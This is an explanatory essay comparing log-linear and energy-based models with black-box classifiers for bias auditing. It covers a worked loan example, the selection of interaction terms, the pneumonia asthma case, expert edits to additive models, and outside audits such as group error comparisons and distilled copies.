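# Auditing models by reading their interaction terms: log-linear and energy-based models compared with black-box classifiers

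## Models that write out how their variables interact

A log-linear model is a statistical model of several variables. The logarithm of the probability of any combination of their values is a sum of terms, each of which depends on only a few of the variables. A term that depends on two or more variables is an interaction term. An auditor checking such a model for bias can look up the term that connects sex and income, for example, and read off how strong the connection is. Statisticians developed these models for tables of counts. Physicists and machine-learning researchers use close relatives of them, such as Ising models, Boltzmann machines and energy-based models.

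A classifier predicts only one variable, such as whether a bank approves a loan, from the others. In a black-box classifier, such as a large neural network, nobody can match each internal number to a variable or group of variables, so an auditor has to feed in cases and compare the outputs. Advocates of models with explicit interaction terms say these models are easier to check and repair, since an auditor who finds a biased term could delete it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what a term is.

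### The formula and its parts

Write x for one full combination of values of the variables x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. A log-linear model gives it the probability

p(x) = exp( θ₁(x₁) + θ₂(x₂) + … + θ₁₂(x₁, x₂) + … + θ₁₂₃(x₁, x₂, x₃) + … ) / Z

Each θ is a number that depends only on the variables in its label. The exponential turns the sum into a product, so a term of 0.69 roughly doubles the weight of a combination, and a term of 0 leaves it unchanged.

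The terms with a single variable are the main effects, which set how common each value is. A model with only main effects treats the variables as independent, so it cannot account for any correlation. Gardella, Marre and Mora (2018), in *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations*, describe it as the usual baseline for recordings of nerve cells for this reason.

Pair terms add the correlations, and their natural unit is the odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. Hammond, van der Heijden and Smith (2023), in *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures*, write the model for yes/no variables so that the exponential of a pair term is exactly an odds ratio. In a model of two variables, a pair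 term of 0 gives an odds ratio of 1, which means the variables are independent.

When a model includes a third variable, the odds ratio between the first two applies at a fixed value of the third. If the ratio differs between the third variable's two values, a three-variable term records the difference. Some patterns appear only when all three variables are considered together. *A Complete Decomposition of KL Error* (Enouen and Sugiyama, 2024) gives the example of two coin flips and a third variable that is 1 exactly when the flips disagree. Any two of the three variables look like unrelated coin flips, but together they determine the third, so a model with only main effects and pairs misses the pattern completely. Real data also contain such structure, though it is less pronounced. On a standard data set about the incomes of 32,561 adults, Enouen and Sugiyama measured the divergence between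 the data and the fitted model, where zero would be a perfect match. It was 8.69 with main effects only, 6.44 with pairs added, and 5.83 with selected larger groups added.

The order of an interaction term is the number of variables in it. With d variables there are 2^d possible groups, so including a term for every group becomes impractical as d grows. Most practitioners keep the model hierarchical, meaning that if it has a term for a group of variables, it also has terms for all the smaller groups within it.

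The normalising constant, Z, is the sum of the weights of all possible combinations. Dividing each weight by Z gives probabilities that add up to one. Z is often hard to compute because there are so many combinations. The 14 columns of the income data allow about 650 billion, so Enouen and Sugiyama had to estimate Z by sampling. Comparing two combinations takes much less computation, because Z is the same for both and cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities.

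The energy of the combination is the negative of the sum inside the exponential, so low energy means high probability. The word "energy" comes from physics.

The statistics behind the formula predate machine learning. Maurice Bartlett worked out the case of three yes/no variables in 1935. According to a lecture on the field's history by the statistician Agresti, Bartlett took "no interaction" to mean that the odds ratio between two variables is the same at each level of the third. Agresti also quotes a 1951 forecast that proved wrong: "Doubtless little use will ever be made of more than a three-dimensional classification." According to *Three Centuries of Categorical Data Analysis* (Fienberg and Rinaldo, 2007), Birch introduced the general expansion into terms in 1963. Yvonne Bishop then extended the method to a study of surgical deaths whose tables were too large for the biggest computers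 of the day.

The Boltzmann machine, a network of on/off units from the 1980s, uses the same formula but includes only single-unit and pairwise terms. In *Boltzmann Machines* (2007), Hinton describes an energy with one bias per unit (a main effect) and one weight per pair of units. Sejnowski extended the model to triples and larger groups in *Higher-Order Boltzmann Machines* (1986), and warned that covering all groups of size k among n units takes on the order of n^k connections.

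When all the variables are in the data, the learning problem has no false optima, as Hinton notes, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is unique if it exists, as Haberman (1973) proved in *Log-Linear Models for Frequency Data*. Two analysts who fit the same terms to the same data therefore get the same probabilities, although their coefficients may differ if they code the variables differently.

### A loan example

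Suppose a model has three yes/no variables: A is the applicant's group (the sensitive attribute, on which the decision should not depend), X is the neighbourhood, and Y is the loan decision, with 1 for approval. The model has no main effects and three pair terms. Each combination of values starts with weight 1, which is multiplied by 4 if A = X, by 3 if X = Y, and by 2 if A = Y. The pair terms are the natural logarithms of these factors, 1.39, 1.10 and 0.69.

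When all three variables agree, the weight is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The weight is 4 if only A and X agree, 3 if only X and Y agree, and 2 if only A and Y agree. Each weight occurs twice, so they sum to Z = 2 × (24 + 4 + 3 + 2) = 66. The probability that an applicant is from group 1, lives in neighbourhood 1 and gets the loan is therefore 24/66, or 36.4%.

| Group A | Neighbourhood X | Weight, approved | Weight, refused | Approval rate |
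|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 | 4 | 85.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 60.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 40.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 24 | 14.3% |

Within each neighbourhood, group 1's approval rate is 25.7 percentage points higher than group 0's. Across both neighbourhoods combined, the gap is 57.6 points, as the bank approves 26 out of 33 applicants from group 1 (78.8%) and 7 out of 33 from group 0 (21.2%). The combined gap is wider because 28 out of 33 applicants in group 1 live in neighbourhood 1, where approval is common, compared with 5 out of 33 in group 0. Neighbourhood is a proxy here, meaning a permitted variable that carries information about the sensitive attribute.

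Statisticians measure the same interaction with odds. In neighbourhood 1 the odds of approval are 6 for group 1 and 1.5 for group 0, a ratio of 4. In neighbourhood 0 they are 2/3 and 1/6, again a ratio of 4. The ratio is 4 rather than 2 because the factor of 2 applies twice, to approval for group 1 and to refusal for group 0. Since the ratio is the same in both neighbourhoods, the example has no three-variable interaction in Bartlett's sense. Describing a bank that favoured group 1 in only one neighbourhood would require a three-variable term.

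### From the joint model to a classifier

The loan model is a joint model: it gives the probability of all three variables together. A classifier for Y follows from it in one step. Fix the applicant's group and neighbourhood, and divide the weight for approval by the weight for refusal. Z appears in both and cancels. The factor for A = X also appears in both, since it does not involve Y, and it cancels as well. What remains, after taking logarithms, is

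log-odds of approval = −1.79 + 2.20·X + 1.39·A

This is a logistic regression, the standard classifier for yes/no outcomes. For A = 1 and X = 1, it gives log-odds of 1.79, or odds of 6 to 1, which is the 85.7% approval rate in the table.

The step works in general. Every term without the outcome disappears and every term with it drops one order, as Hammond and colleagues show for three variables. A pair term that contains the outcome becomes the coefficient of a single variable, and a three-variable term that contains it becomes the coefficient of a pair.

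*A Constructive Procedure for Modeling Categorical Variables* (Cheng, Liou and colleagues, 2018) reports log-linear models fitted to seven yes/no variables for 354 stroke patients and 1,518 controls. One of its two preferred models has three-variable terms such as age–hypertension–stroke, plus pair terms for gender–smoking and smoking–stroke. No term in this model contains both gender and stroke, so the stroke classifier derived from it leaves gender out, although the joint model still links gender to smoking and smoking to stroke. The other preferred model fits almost equally well (176.5 against 175.4 on a score that trades accuracy against the number of terms) and includes a gender–smoking–stroke term. The data therefore left open whether gender belongs in the classifier, and an auditor who had seen only one of the two models would not have known this.

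The joint model cannot be recovered from the classifier. Suppose that in another city the factor for A = X is 10 instead of 4. The weights become 60, 10, 3 and 2, but the classifier stays exactly the same. Group 1 in neighbourhood 1, for example, still has an approval rate of 60/70, or 85.7%. The overall approval rates, however, are now 82.7% and 17.3%, so the gap grows from 58 points to 65. The classifier's coefficients are compatible with either city. Only the joint model includes a number for the link between group and neighbourhood, and an auditor without that model needs data on who the applicants are to estimate the link.

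A joint model can also classify any other column without further training. Enouen and Sugiyama's model of the income data predicted income correctly for 85.2% of people, race for 86.5% and gender for 84.5%. A model that can predict race from the remaining columns has evidently learned links between race and those columns, and in a log-linear model each link is a term that an auditor can look up.

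### Additive classifiers with pair tables

Anyone who needs only the classifier can skip the joint model and still keep the terms separate. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed classifiers of the form

log-odds of Y = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

with one curve fᵢ for each variable and a small number of pair tables fᵢⱼ. Since there are many possible pairs, they also devised a fast method, called FAST, to rank them and keep the promising ones.

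The best-known implementation is the explainable boosting machine. *Explainable Boosting Machine*, a page in the documentation of the InterpretML software package, explains that the training algorithm improves one variable's curve at a time by a very small step and cycles through the variables many times, so their order hardly matters. Boosted decision trees fit the curves, but afterwards each curve is a lookup table, and the model makes a prediction by looking up one value per term and adding them. The loan classifier would need a curve for neighbourhood with two values that differ by 2.20, a curve for group with two values that differ by 1.39, and no pair table.

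In an explainable boosting machine, the pair table for group and neighbourhood describes how the two act together on the loan decision, and it corresponds to the three-variable term A–X–Y in the joint model. It does not show whether group 1 tends to live in neighbourhood 1. In the loan example, the table is empty even though group and neighbourhood are strongly linked.

On tabular data, models that write out their interactions can be about as accurate as black-box models. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which explainable boosting machines performed comparably to XGBoost, a popular black-box method that adds up many decision trees. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), explainable boosting machines had the best average rank among the interpretable models on a collection of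 regression data sets and also outperformed XGBoost, with help from a separate method that chose their four interactions.

### Energy functions without readable terms

Log-linear models belong to the larger family of energy-based models, not all of which are readable. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) defines an energy-based model by p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where the energy E may be any function that yields a single number and a finite Z. E is a sum of small terms in a log-linear model, but it can also be a deep neural network that takes in all the variables at once, in which case there is no term for group and neighbourhood to look up. Dai and Du include image generators, language models and planning methods under the same definition, so an auditor learns almost nothing from the label alone. Even a Boltzmann machine is harder to read once it has hidden units,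 which are variables inside the model that are not in the data.

Ordinary classifiers fit the definition too. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, start from the standard neural classifier, which computes one score f(x)[y] for each possible class y and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum (the softmax function). They then define a joint model from the same scores:

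p(x, y) = exp( f(x)[y] ) / Z

A classifier can always be rewritten as an energy-based model by setting the energy to the negative of the classifier's score. Conditioning on x cancels the normalizing constant Z and returns exactly the original classifier. The rewriting adds no readable interaction terms, because the scores still come from the same network.

Rewriting a classifier as a joint model also does not recover the links between the inputs. Adding a constant to all the scores of one input leaves the classifier unchanged but changes the probability that the joint model assigns to that input. In the loan example, if refusal scores 0 and approval scores the log-odds from the formula above, the joint model puts 66% of applicants in the neighbourhood that matches their group. If approval instead scores half the log-odds and refusal scores minus half, the classifier is the same but the figure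 is 58%. The true figure is 84.8%.

To get a meaningful joint model, Grathwohl and colleagues had to train the network on the distribution of the inputs as well. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, their model classified 92.9% of images correctly, against 95.8% for a standard network of similar design, and it could also generate images. The joint model is useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs, which was one of their aims, but it is no better than the original classifier for an auditor who wants to know which features act together.

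### What an auditor wants to learn

An auditor of the loan decisions would first want to know whether two applicants who differ only in their group are treated differently. The A–Y term shows this, as does the coefficient 1.39 in the classifier. To work out how much of the overall gap runs through neighbourhood, the auditor needs both the X–Y term and the A–X term, and only the joint model contains the A–X term. If the bank plans to change something, the auditor also needs a forecast of the gap after the change, which finding the responsible term does not provide.

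A log-linear model fitted to past decisions describes those decisions. If the bank now decides with a different classifier trained on the same records, the log-linear terms describe that classifier's training data, and the classifier may have learned more or less of the pattern. If the bank decides with an explainable boosting machine, the terms describe the model it actually uses, but there is no term for the link between group and neighbourhood.

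The terms must also be simple enough for a person to judge. In the loan example, each term is a single number. In an explainable boosting machine, a pair table for age and income can have hundreds of cells, and Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the learned surfaces are often too jagged for anyone to check against expert knowledge. Koike therefore restricts every pair function to one simple, lopsided bell shape. On six benchmark data sets, the resulting models were about as accurate as additive models without pair tables and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted ones.

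## The case for reading and removing biased terms

Enouen and Sugiyama write that biased terms in their log-linear model of the income data "could be directly inspected, analyzed, and removed". They argue that it can be unclear whether an ordinary income classifier relies on sensitive features at all. Removing race and gender from the training data does not help enough, because the remaining columns still contain the bias.

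The loan example supports their last point. Suppose the bank drops the group column and fits a new logistic regression on neighbourhood alone. The coefficient of neighbourhood rises from 2.20 to 3.01, since neighbourhood now also stands in for group, and the approval rates of the two groups still differ by 44 percentage points. An auditor who opens this classifier cannot tell how much of the 3.01 is due to neighbourhood itself. If the bank keeps the group column, the auditor finds separate coefficients of 2.20 for neighbourhood and 1.39 for group.

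So the advocates want the sensitive attribute in the model, where its effect has a label.

### How a term gets into the model

An auditor can read only the terms that someone has put into the model. The 14 columns of the income data form more than 16,000 possible groups, and Enouen and Sugiyama wrote an algorithm, MAHGenTa (short for Mode-Attributing Hierarchy for Generating Tabular data), to choose among them. It starts with no terms and repeats four steps:

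1. List the candidates. Single variables qualify at once, and a larger group qualifies when more than 30% of its next-smaller subgroups are already in the model.
2. Score every candidate on the training data and add the ten best, with all their values set to zero.
3. Train the old and new terms together by gradient descent.
4. Measure the error on separate validation data, and stop when it no longer falls.

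The score in step 2 builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure of mismatch behind the figures for the income data in the previous section. For two distributions p and q it is

D(p; q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

For a pair of variables, the score is their mutual information, which is the divergence between their actual joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. For a larger group S, the algorithm measures how far the group's distribution is from uniform, subtracts the same quantity for the subgroups with one variable fewer, adds it back for those with two fewer, and so on:

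J(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) D(p_T; uniform), summed over all subgroups T of S

J can be negative for groups of three or more, so the algorithm ranks candidates by its absolute value.

In step 3, the algorithm trains each entry of a term by comparing how often that combination of values occurs in the data with how often the model produces it, then moving the entry by half the difference. In the loan example, approved applicants from group 1 make up 39.4% of all applicants. A model with the A–X and X–Y terms but not yet A–Y produces 36.1%, so the first step raises the A–Y entry for that combination by about 0.017. The problem is convex, so small enough steps lead to the best possible values for the chosen terms. The model's own frequencies are difficult to compute, and Enouen and Sugiyama have to estimate them by sampling; their two larger runs took several days.

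The selection of terms has no such guarantee, because the algorithm adds whichever term looks best at each step and never reconsiders it. It also stops early on purpose. Half of each data set is kept for final testing, and the algorithm trains on 70% of the rest, or about 11,400 people for the income data. In tests on artificial data, where Enouen and Sugiyama knew which terms belonged in the model, the algorithm's selection fitted small samples better than the true set of terms did. This is good for prediction, but it means an auditor may find a term missing because the sample was too small to support it, rather than because the variables don't interact.

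### Refined information

The ideal score for a candidate would be the amount by which it actually improves the fit. Enouen and Sugiyama call this amount refined information. If I is the set of terms already in the model, p_I the best fit to the data p with those terms, and S the new term, then

refined information of S at I = D(p; p_I) − D(p; p_(I+S))

Adding a term to a log-linear model and refitting it never increases the model's divergence from the data. If an analyst starts from a uniform distribution and adds terms one at a time until the model matches the data, the reductions in divergence add up to the divergence between the data and the uniform distribution, so each term receives a share of the total.

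How large a share depends on what was in the model before. The loan example has a total of 0.511 to distribute over its three pair terms (in natural logarithms):

| Order in which the terms enter | A–X | X–Y | A–Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–X, then X–Y, then A–Y | 0.268 | 0.219 | 0.024 | 0.511 |
| A–Y, then A–X, then X–Y | 0.268 | 0.067 | 0.176 | 0.511 |

If the A–Y term enters first, its contribution includes every connection between group and loan, including the one that runs through neighbourhood. If it enters last, its contribution includes only what the other two terms cannot reproduce. The finished model is the same in both cases, with an A–Y term of 0.69, but an auditor who ranks terms by their contribution would attribute a third of the total to direct favouritism in the first case and a twentieth in the second.

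Enouen and Sugiyama are aware of this and define two standard values for each term. The first is its contribution when the model contains only the term's own subgroups, and the second is its contribution when the model already contains everything except the term and the larger groups that include it. For A–Y these are 0.176 and 0.024. In their own example, a variable A influences both B and C, and the pair B–C contributes on its own but adds nothing once the model includes A's links to both. An auditor would benefit from asking for both values, since a big difference suggests a proxy.

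During its search, MAHGenTa uses the score |J| as a substitute for refined information, because computing refined information for each group of three or more variables would require fitting a model. To check the substitute, Enouen and Sugiyama drew 100 random distributions each for three, four and five variables and compared the score of the full group with its refined information. The correlations were 0.87, 0.76 and 0.64, so the substitute gets worse as groups get larger.

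The scoring can go wrong even in the loan example. The three-variable group A–X–Y scores 0.152, close to the 0.176 of A–Y, although the true three-variable term is zero and adds nothing once the model includes the pairs. This error is fairly harmless, because training would leave the term near zero and an auditor would see that. A real interaction with a low score is a worse problem for an audit, because it may never enter the model.

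### What the models of real data show

Enouen and Sugiyama fitted three kinds of model to the income data, data on 8,124 mushrooms described by 23 columns, and data on 286 breast-cancer patients. The table gives each model's divergence from the data; lower is better.

| Model | Income | Mushrooms | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects only | 8.692 | 15.477 | 5.991 |
| Main effects and pairs | 6.444 | 4.472 | 5.652 |
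| MAHGenTa, with larger groups | 5.832 | 2.212 | 5.176 |

Adding terms that link three or more columns helped on all three data sets. In the breast-cancer data, these terms helped more than the pair terms had, though the margins of error are wide because there were so few patients. MAHGenTa also leaves out pairs that don't help, so some of its advantage over the pair model may come from having fewer unnecessary terms. Still, the results suggest that auditing a population by reading only pair terms could miss a bias that involves three or more columns.

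As expected, none of the models gets near zero. The test records cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so even a model with exactly the right probabilities would not match them perfectly.

The accuracies are more relevant to the question of bias. Enouen and Sugiyama compared their joint model's predictions with those of logistic regressions trained separately for each column of the data. The second column of the next table shows the share of people with the most common value, which is the accuracy a model would get by always guessing that value.

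| Column predicted | Always guessing the commonest value | Pair model | MAHGenTa | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | about 76% | 84.2% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| Race | about 85.4% | 84.9% | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| Gender | about 67% | 83.6% | 84.5% | 84.4% |

MAHGenTa's 86.5% accuracy on race is poor evidence on its own that the model has learned much about race, because about 85.4% of the people in the data are White. The model beats always guessing White by about one percentage point, and the pair model does slightly worse than that guess. This doesn't prove that race has only weak links to the other columns. A model could raise the probability that someone is Black from 10% to 40% on good evidence and still guess White, which would leave its accuracy unchanged.

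For gender, however, the model beats the constant guess by more than 17 points, partly because the data include a family relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife". Deleting the gender column from this data set would hide very little about a person's gender, so these results support the claim that removing sensitive labels is not enough.

Enouen and Sugiyama don't test the rest of the proposal. Their model's accuracy on gender shows that it has learned links between gender and some other variable, but not necessarily the links between gender and income that matter for a biased income prediction. They don't list the terms the model learned for these columns, and they report no trial in which they removed one and measured the effect. They say only that biased terms "could" be removed. The people who have changed terms in fitted models mostly work with additive classifiers,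 where the practice is more than ten years old.

### Choosing pairs for a classifier

The same selection problem arises on a smaller scale in additive classifiers with pair tables, since they stop at pairs. The FAST method of Lou and colleagues ranks pairs using the residuals, which are the errors left after the single-variable curves have been fitted and frozen. For each pair, it cuts each variable's range once, dividing the data into four quadrants, and uses the average residual in each quadrant as the prediction. It tries all positions for the two cuts and keeps the best. The more of the residual error the four averages explain, the higher the pair ranks. The analyst then adds the top pairs and fits a full table for each.

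FAST thus ranks pairs by the current model's remaining errors, whereas MAHGenTa's score does not depend on the current model. On 10,000 data points generated from an artificial formula, FAST took about ten seconds to rank all the pairs, including the time to fit the curves, while the most accurate competing method took almost a week.

The formula had 10 variables and 11 true interactions. FAST ranked 10 of the interactions first but placed a false pair above the eleventh. With 100 variables there are 4,950 pairs, and Lou and colleagues found that FAST needed a million samples or more to rank them well.

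Correlated variables cause an error that matters more for audits. If income and age interact, and postcode closely tracks income, then postcode and age will also appear to interact. Lou and colleagues built an artificial case like this, with correlations of 0.5 and 0.95, and FAST proposed the false pair. When they fitted the tables for the top 20 pairs together, the false pair's weight shrank quickly. An auditor should therefore read the fitted tables rather than the list of candidates, and should be careful with a weak table whose variables are both correlated with something else in the model.

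Lou and colleagues found that adding pairwise terms made additive models nearly as accurate as random forests, a black-box method that averages many decision trees. They tested the methods on ten data sets and scaled the errors so that additive models without pairs averaged 1. Adding pairs reduced the error to 0.84 on problems with a numerical outcome and 0.81 on classification, compared with 0.83 and 0.79 for random forests. However, their models could include up to 1,000 pairs each, far more than anyone would read.

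### The asthma term

The standard example of a dangerous term comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s a large American project tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

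Another team in the project was testing a method that learns readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying below that of the general population. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home the patients who most needed treatment.

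If the rules contained this pattern, the neural networks had surely learned it too. The team could have fixed this, for instance by retraining the networks without asthma patients or without the asthma column, but they decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example: pregnant women may also receive aggressive treatment for pneumonia, so a network might classify them as low-risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. Asthma also appeared to lower risk in that model, but anyone could see the coefficient and change it.

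I think this is the best argument the advocates have, and it doesn't depend on deletion working perfectly.

A tester who probes a model from outside finds the problems they thought to look for, but someone who reads all the model's terms can also find problems that nobody suspected.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive classifier. Their data had 46 columns and covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The model had 56 terms, made up of 46 single-variable curves and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression, so here the readable model was no less accurate. The asthma pattern appeared again, as a curve with two values. Reading the other terms, the team found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The 1990s researchers had noticed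 neither pattern, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause is again earlier and more intensive care.

Caruana and colleagues propose repairing the asthma term either by setting it to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or by having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training data, so removing one leaves the average risk score unchanged. They do not report comparing the model before and after either repair.

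Such a comparison would be hard to make. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and those with asthma had received the same intensive care. On these data, the unrepaired model is right and a repaired one would probably score worse. Caruana (2022) notes in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that learning exactly these patterns gives a model high test accuracy. Settling the matter would require the death rate of asthma patients who received the same care as everyone else, which no hospital could ethically collect.

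The asthma term is a main effect of the classifier, since it involves one input. In a joint model it would be the pair term that links asthma and death, so the example carries over to log-linear models. But the example doesn't show two inputs acting together, and asthma is not a sensitive attribute like the one in the loan example. The doctors wanted the model to take asthma into account, but as raising the risk of death rather than lowering it.

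Caruana's general rule from such cases is to leave the offending variables in, let the model become as biased as it can, and then delete or edit the biased terms. In the loan classifier, keeping the group column gives the favouritism its own coefficient, which the bank can delete. Deleting it may not remove the whole gap between the groups.

The rule is for people who train their own models. In *Explanation & Interpretability*, an earlier set of lecture slides, Caruana tells people who receive a finished model or have no access to the training data to use methods for explaining black boxes.

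### Clinicians edit the curves

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool called GAM Changer that lets doctors make such repairs without writing code. The user selects part of the curve for one variable and can flatten it, smooth it, delete its effect or make it rise steadily. The tool immediately recalculates the accuracy for all patients, for those the edit affects, and for chosen subgroups such as women. It also records every edit, and the user can undo any of them.

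A physician on the team used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, trained on 26,564 patients. The risk curve for body temperature peaked at 96°F, which made no physiological sense, so the physician smoothed out the peak. The curve also dipped between 103°F and 104°F, which may have happened because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings a fever down before they treat for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip, concerned that the model would make these children look healthier than they were. For very low blood pressure, where the data were sparse and probably contained measurement errors, the physician raised the predicted risk, preferring false alarms to missed cases.

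For fast breathing, the physician chose an edit that only kept the curve from falling. This preserved a plateau that a straight line would have removed along with the bumps. The physician thought the plateau was real because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe fast without having sepsis. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a large hospital would adapt the edited model for use.

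The team then edited the pneumonia model, whose predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100. They raised it to the level of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000, the edit affected 28 people and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. The team removed the effect of asthma, so the model now treats asthma patients as average. Wang and colleagues call this a conservative step, since the true risk may well be above average, and say further experiments are needed.

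These checks help catch accidents, but they cannot show that an edit is right, because the 5,000 patients were a random sample of the training data and so reflected the same history of treatment. From a small loss of accuracy, the doctors can tell that they have not broken the model. They had to judge for themselves whether patients over 100 really have the higher risk, and they did so on the principle that wrongly withholding care is the worse mistake.

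Experts can also disagree about what needs repair. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists the tool and a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. The model scored borrowers with almost no debt lower than those with a little. Five of the seven found this plausible, since people without debts may have no experience with credit. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one to make the relationship consistent and the other because they thought a lender should not punish people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth would not change it without asking a finance expert.

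All seven participants had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own work, and several already changed their models when this happened, usually by dropping variables or retraining. Two did so for legal reasons, because lenders have to explain a refusal to the applicant and a nonsensical explanation causes trouble. But one participant thought retraining was more objective than editing by hand, and another worried that anyone with the tool could add whatever relationship they liked. Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards would not stop a user from deliberately putting a harmful bias into a model.

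### Edits since 2025

Recent work applies the practice in engineering and the earth sciences. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) uses an explainable boosting machine to find overshooting tops, the domes that strong storms push up above the surrounding cloud, in satellite images. It describes editing as a local change to the model's strategy, in which an expert decides whether the model should report a detection in one region of the input values. A linear regression does not allow local edits because it has one coefficient per variable, so any change applies across that variable's whole range. The correction for patients over 100 was also a local edit.

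*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) applies the same type of model to sideways ground movement in earthquakes. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses a procedure close to Caruana's rule. It trains the full model for the best possible accuracy, then prunes or extends it with an expert's help, accepting that accuracy may fall. The paper's reason is that a transparent model can still contain explanations that an expert would not accept. None of these three applications involves a sensitive attribute, and the experts are correcting a model's physics, which they know about independently of the model. An auditor who wants to remove the effect of race or gender from a loan model instead has to decide what the right answer would have been.

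## The case for auditing a black box from outside

An auditor can also study a model without looking inside it, by checking whom it approves, how often it is wrong about each group, and how its answers change when the inputs change. Supporters of this approach argue that a biased model harms people through its decisions, so an audit should examine those decisions. Outside audits also work on any model, so a bank can use the most accurate one it can find.

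In the loan example, an auditor can compute the approval gaps and the odds ratio from just a list of applicants with their group, neighbourhood and decision. If the bank also answers made-up applications, the auditor can change only the group of an applicant from neighbourhood 1 and see the chance of approval fall from 85.7% to 60.0%.

### Comparing decisions and errors across groups

The simplest outside audit compares how often the model approves members of each group. A legal rule of thumb treats a ratio of approval rates below 80% as possible discrimination. In the loan example, the ratio is 21.2 to 78.8, or 27%.

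If the auditor also knows the true outcomes, the comparison can cover errors. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using 442,067 people's answers to a US health survey. They set each model's threshold to catch about 85% of cases overall. An explainable boosting machine caught 89.0% of the cases among men but only 75.4% among women. Over five runs, the gap between men and women averaged 12.8 percentage points for this model and 12.7 for XGBoost, and measuring it didn't require looking inside either model.

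Correcting the model also didn't require looking inside it. Separate thresholds for men and women cut XGBoost's gap to 1.1 points. However, false alarms rose slightly, and the difference between the sexes in the share of flagged people who had had a heart attack grew from 3.8 to 7.0 points. Someone has to decide which kind of error should be equal, and reading the model's terms would not settle that.

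A gap between groups can also have causes outside the model. Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, used randomised experiments to distinguish these causes from the model's own effects. In one, a blood bank had texted people picked at random from 60,000 potential donors, offering a small prize for giving blood. The researchers could use these data to test any algorithm for choosing whom to invite. They kept only the people for whom the algorithm's choice matched the random assignment and looked at how many of them donated.

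They then computed two ratios between groups, where 100% means equality. One compares the share of each group that the algorithm would invite, and the other compares the average outcome among those invited. For men and women, a neural network scored 87.0% on invitations and 62.0% on outcomes. Most of the outcome gap would exist without any algorithm, because inviting people at random scored 62.8%. In an experiment with 100,000 customers of an online retailer, by contrast, random invitations scored 96.7% and the network 66.1%, so the network produced most of the gap.

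These tests cover only the groups someone thought to compare, so the advocates' point about the asthma term applies here. Finding a gap between groups also doesn't show which inputs produce it.

### Fitting a readable copy

To find out where a gap comes from, an auditor can train a readable model to imitate the black box and examine that model instead. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a version of this method for auditors who cannot query the black box. This version needs only records of people's features, scores and actual outcomes.

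The auditor trains two additive models with pair tables on the same people. One, the copy, predicts the black box's score, and the other predicts the real outcome. Since both are sums of curves and tables, the auditor can subtract the outcome model from the copy term by term. A positive difference means the black box assigns more risk to a feature value than the outcomes justify. Tan and colleagues compute confidence intervals for the differences, and they rescale the black box's score first if it is not in line with the outcomes.

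The first tests used scores whose workings were at least partly public. One was a simple score for weapon possession, applied to 126,457 police stops in New York. The copy recovered the score's three weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of zero. For a Chicago police score that predicts involvement in shootings, the police had released 16 features and said that the score used only 8. The copy's curves for the other 8, which included race and sex, were flat.

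COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, was harder to copy. The copy assigned African Americans more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcomes supported, although such findings can change with the form of the model. The copy was also inaccurate, with a typical error of 2.0 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better.

Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS uses features missing from their data. If it does, and if those features help predict reoffending, the copy and the outcome model should make errors on the same people. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores in the study. A correlation of that size is weak evidence by itself. But adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the copy's error only from 2.00 to 1.98, so a shortage of data probably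 doesn't explain the error that remains.

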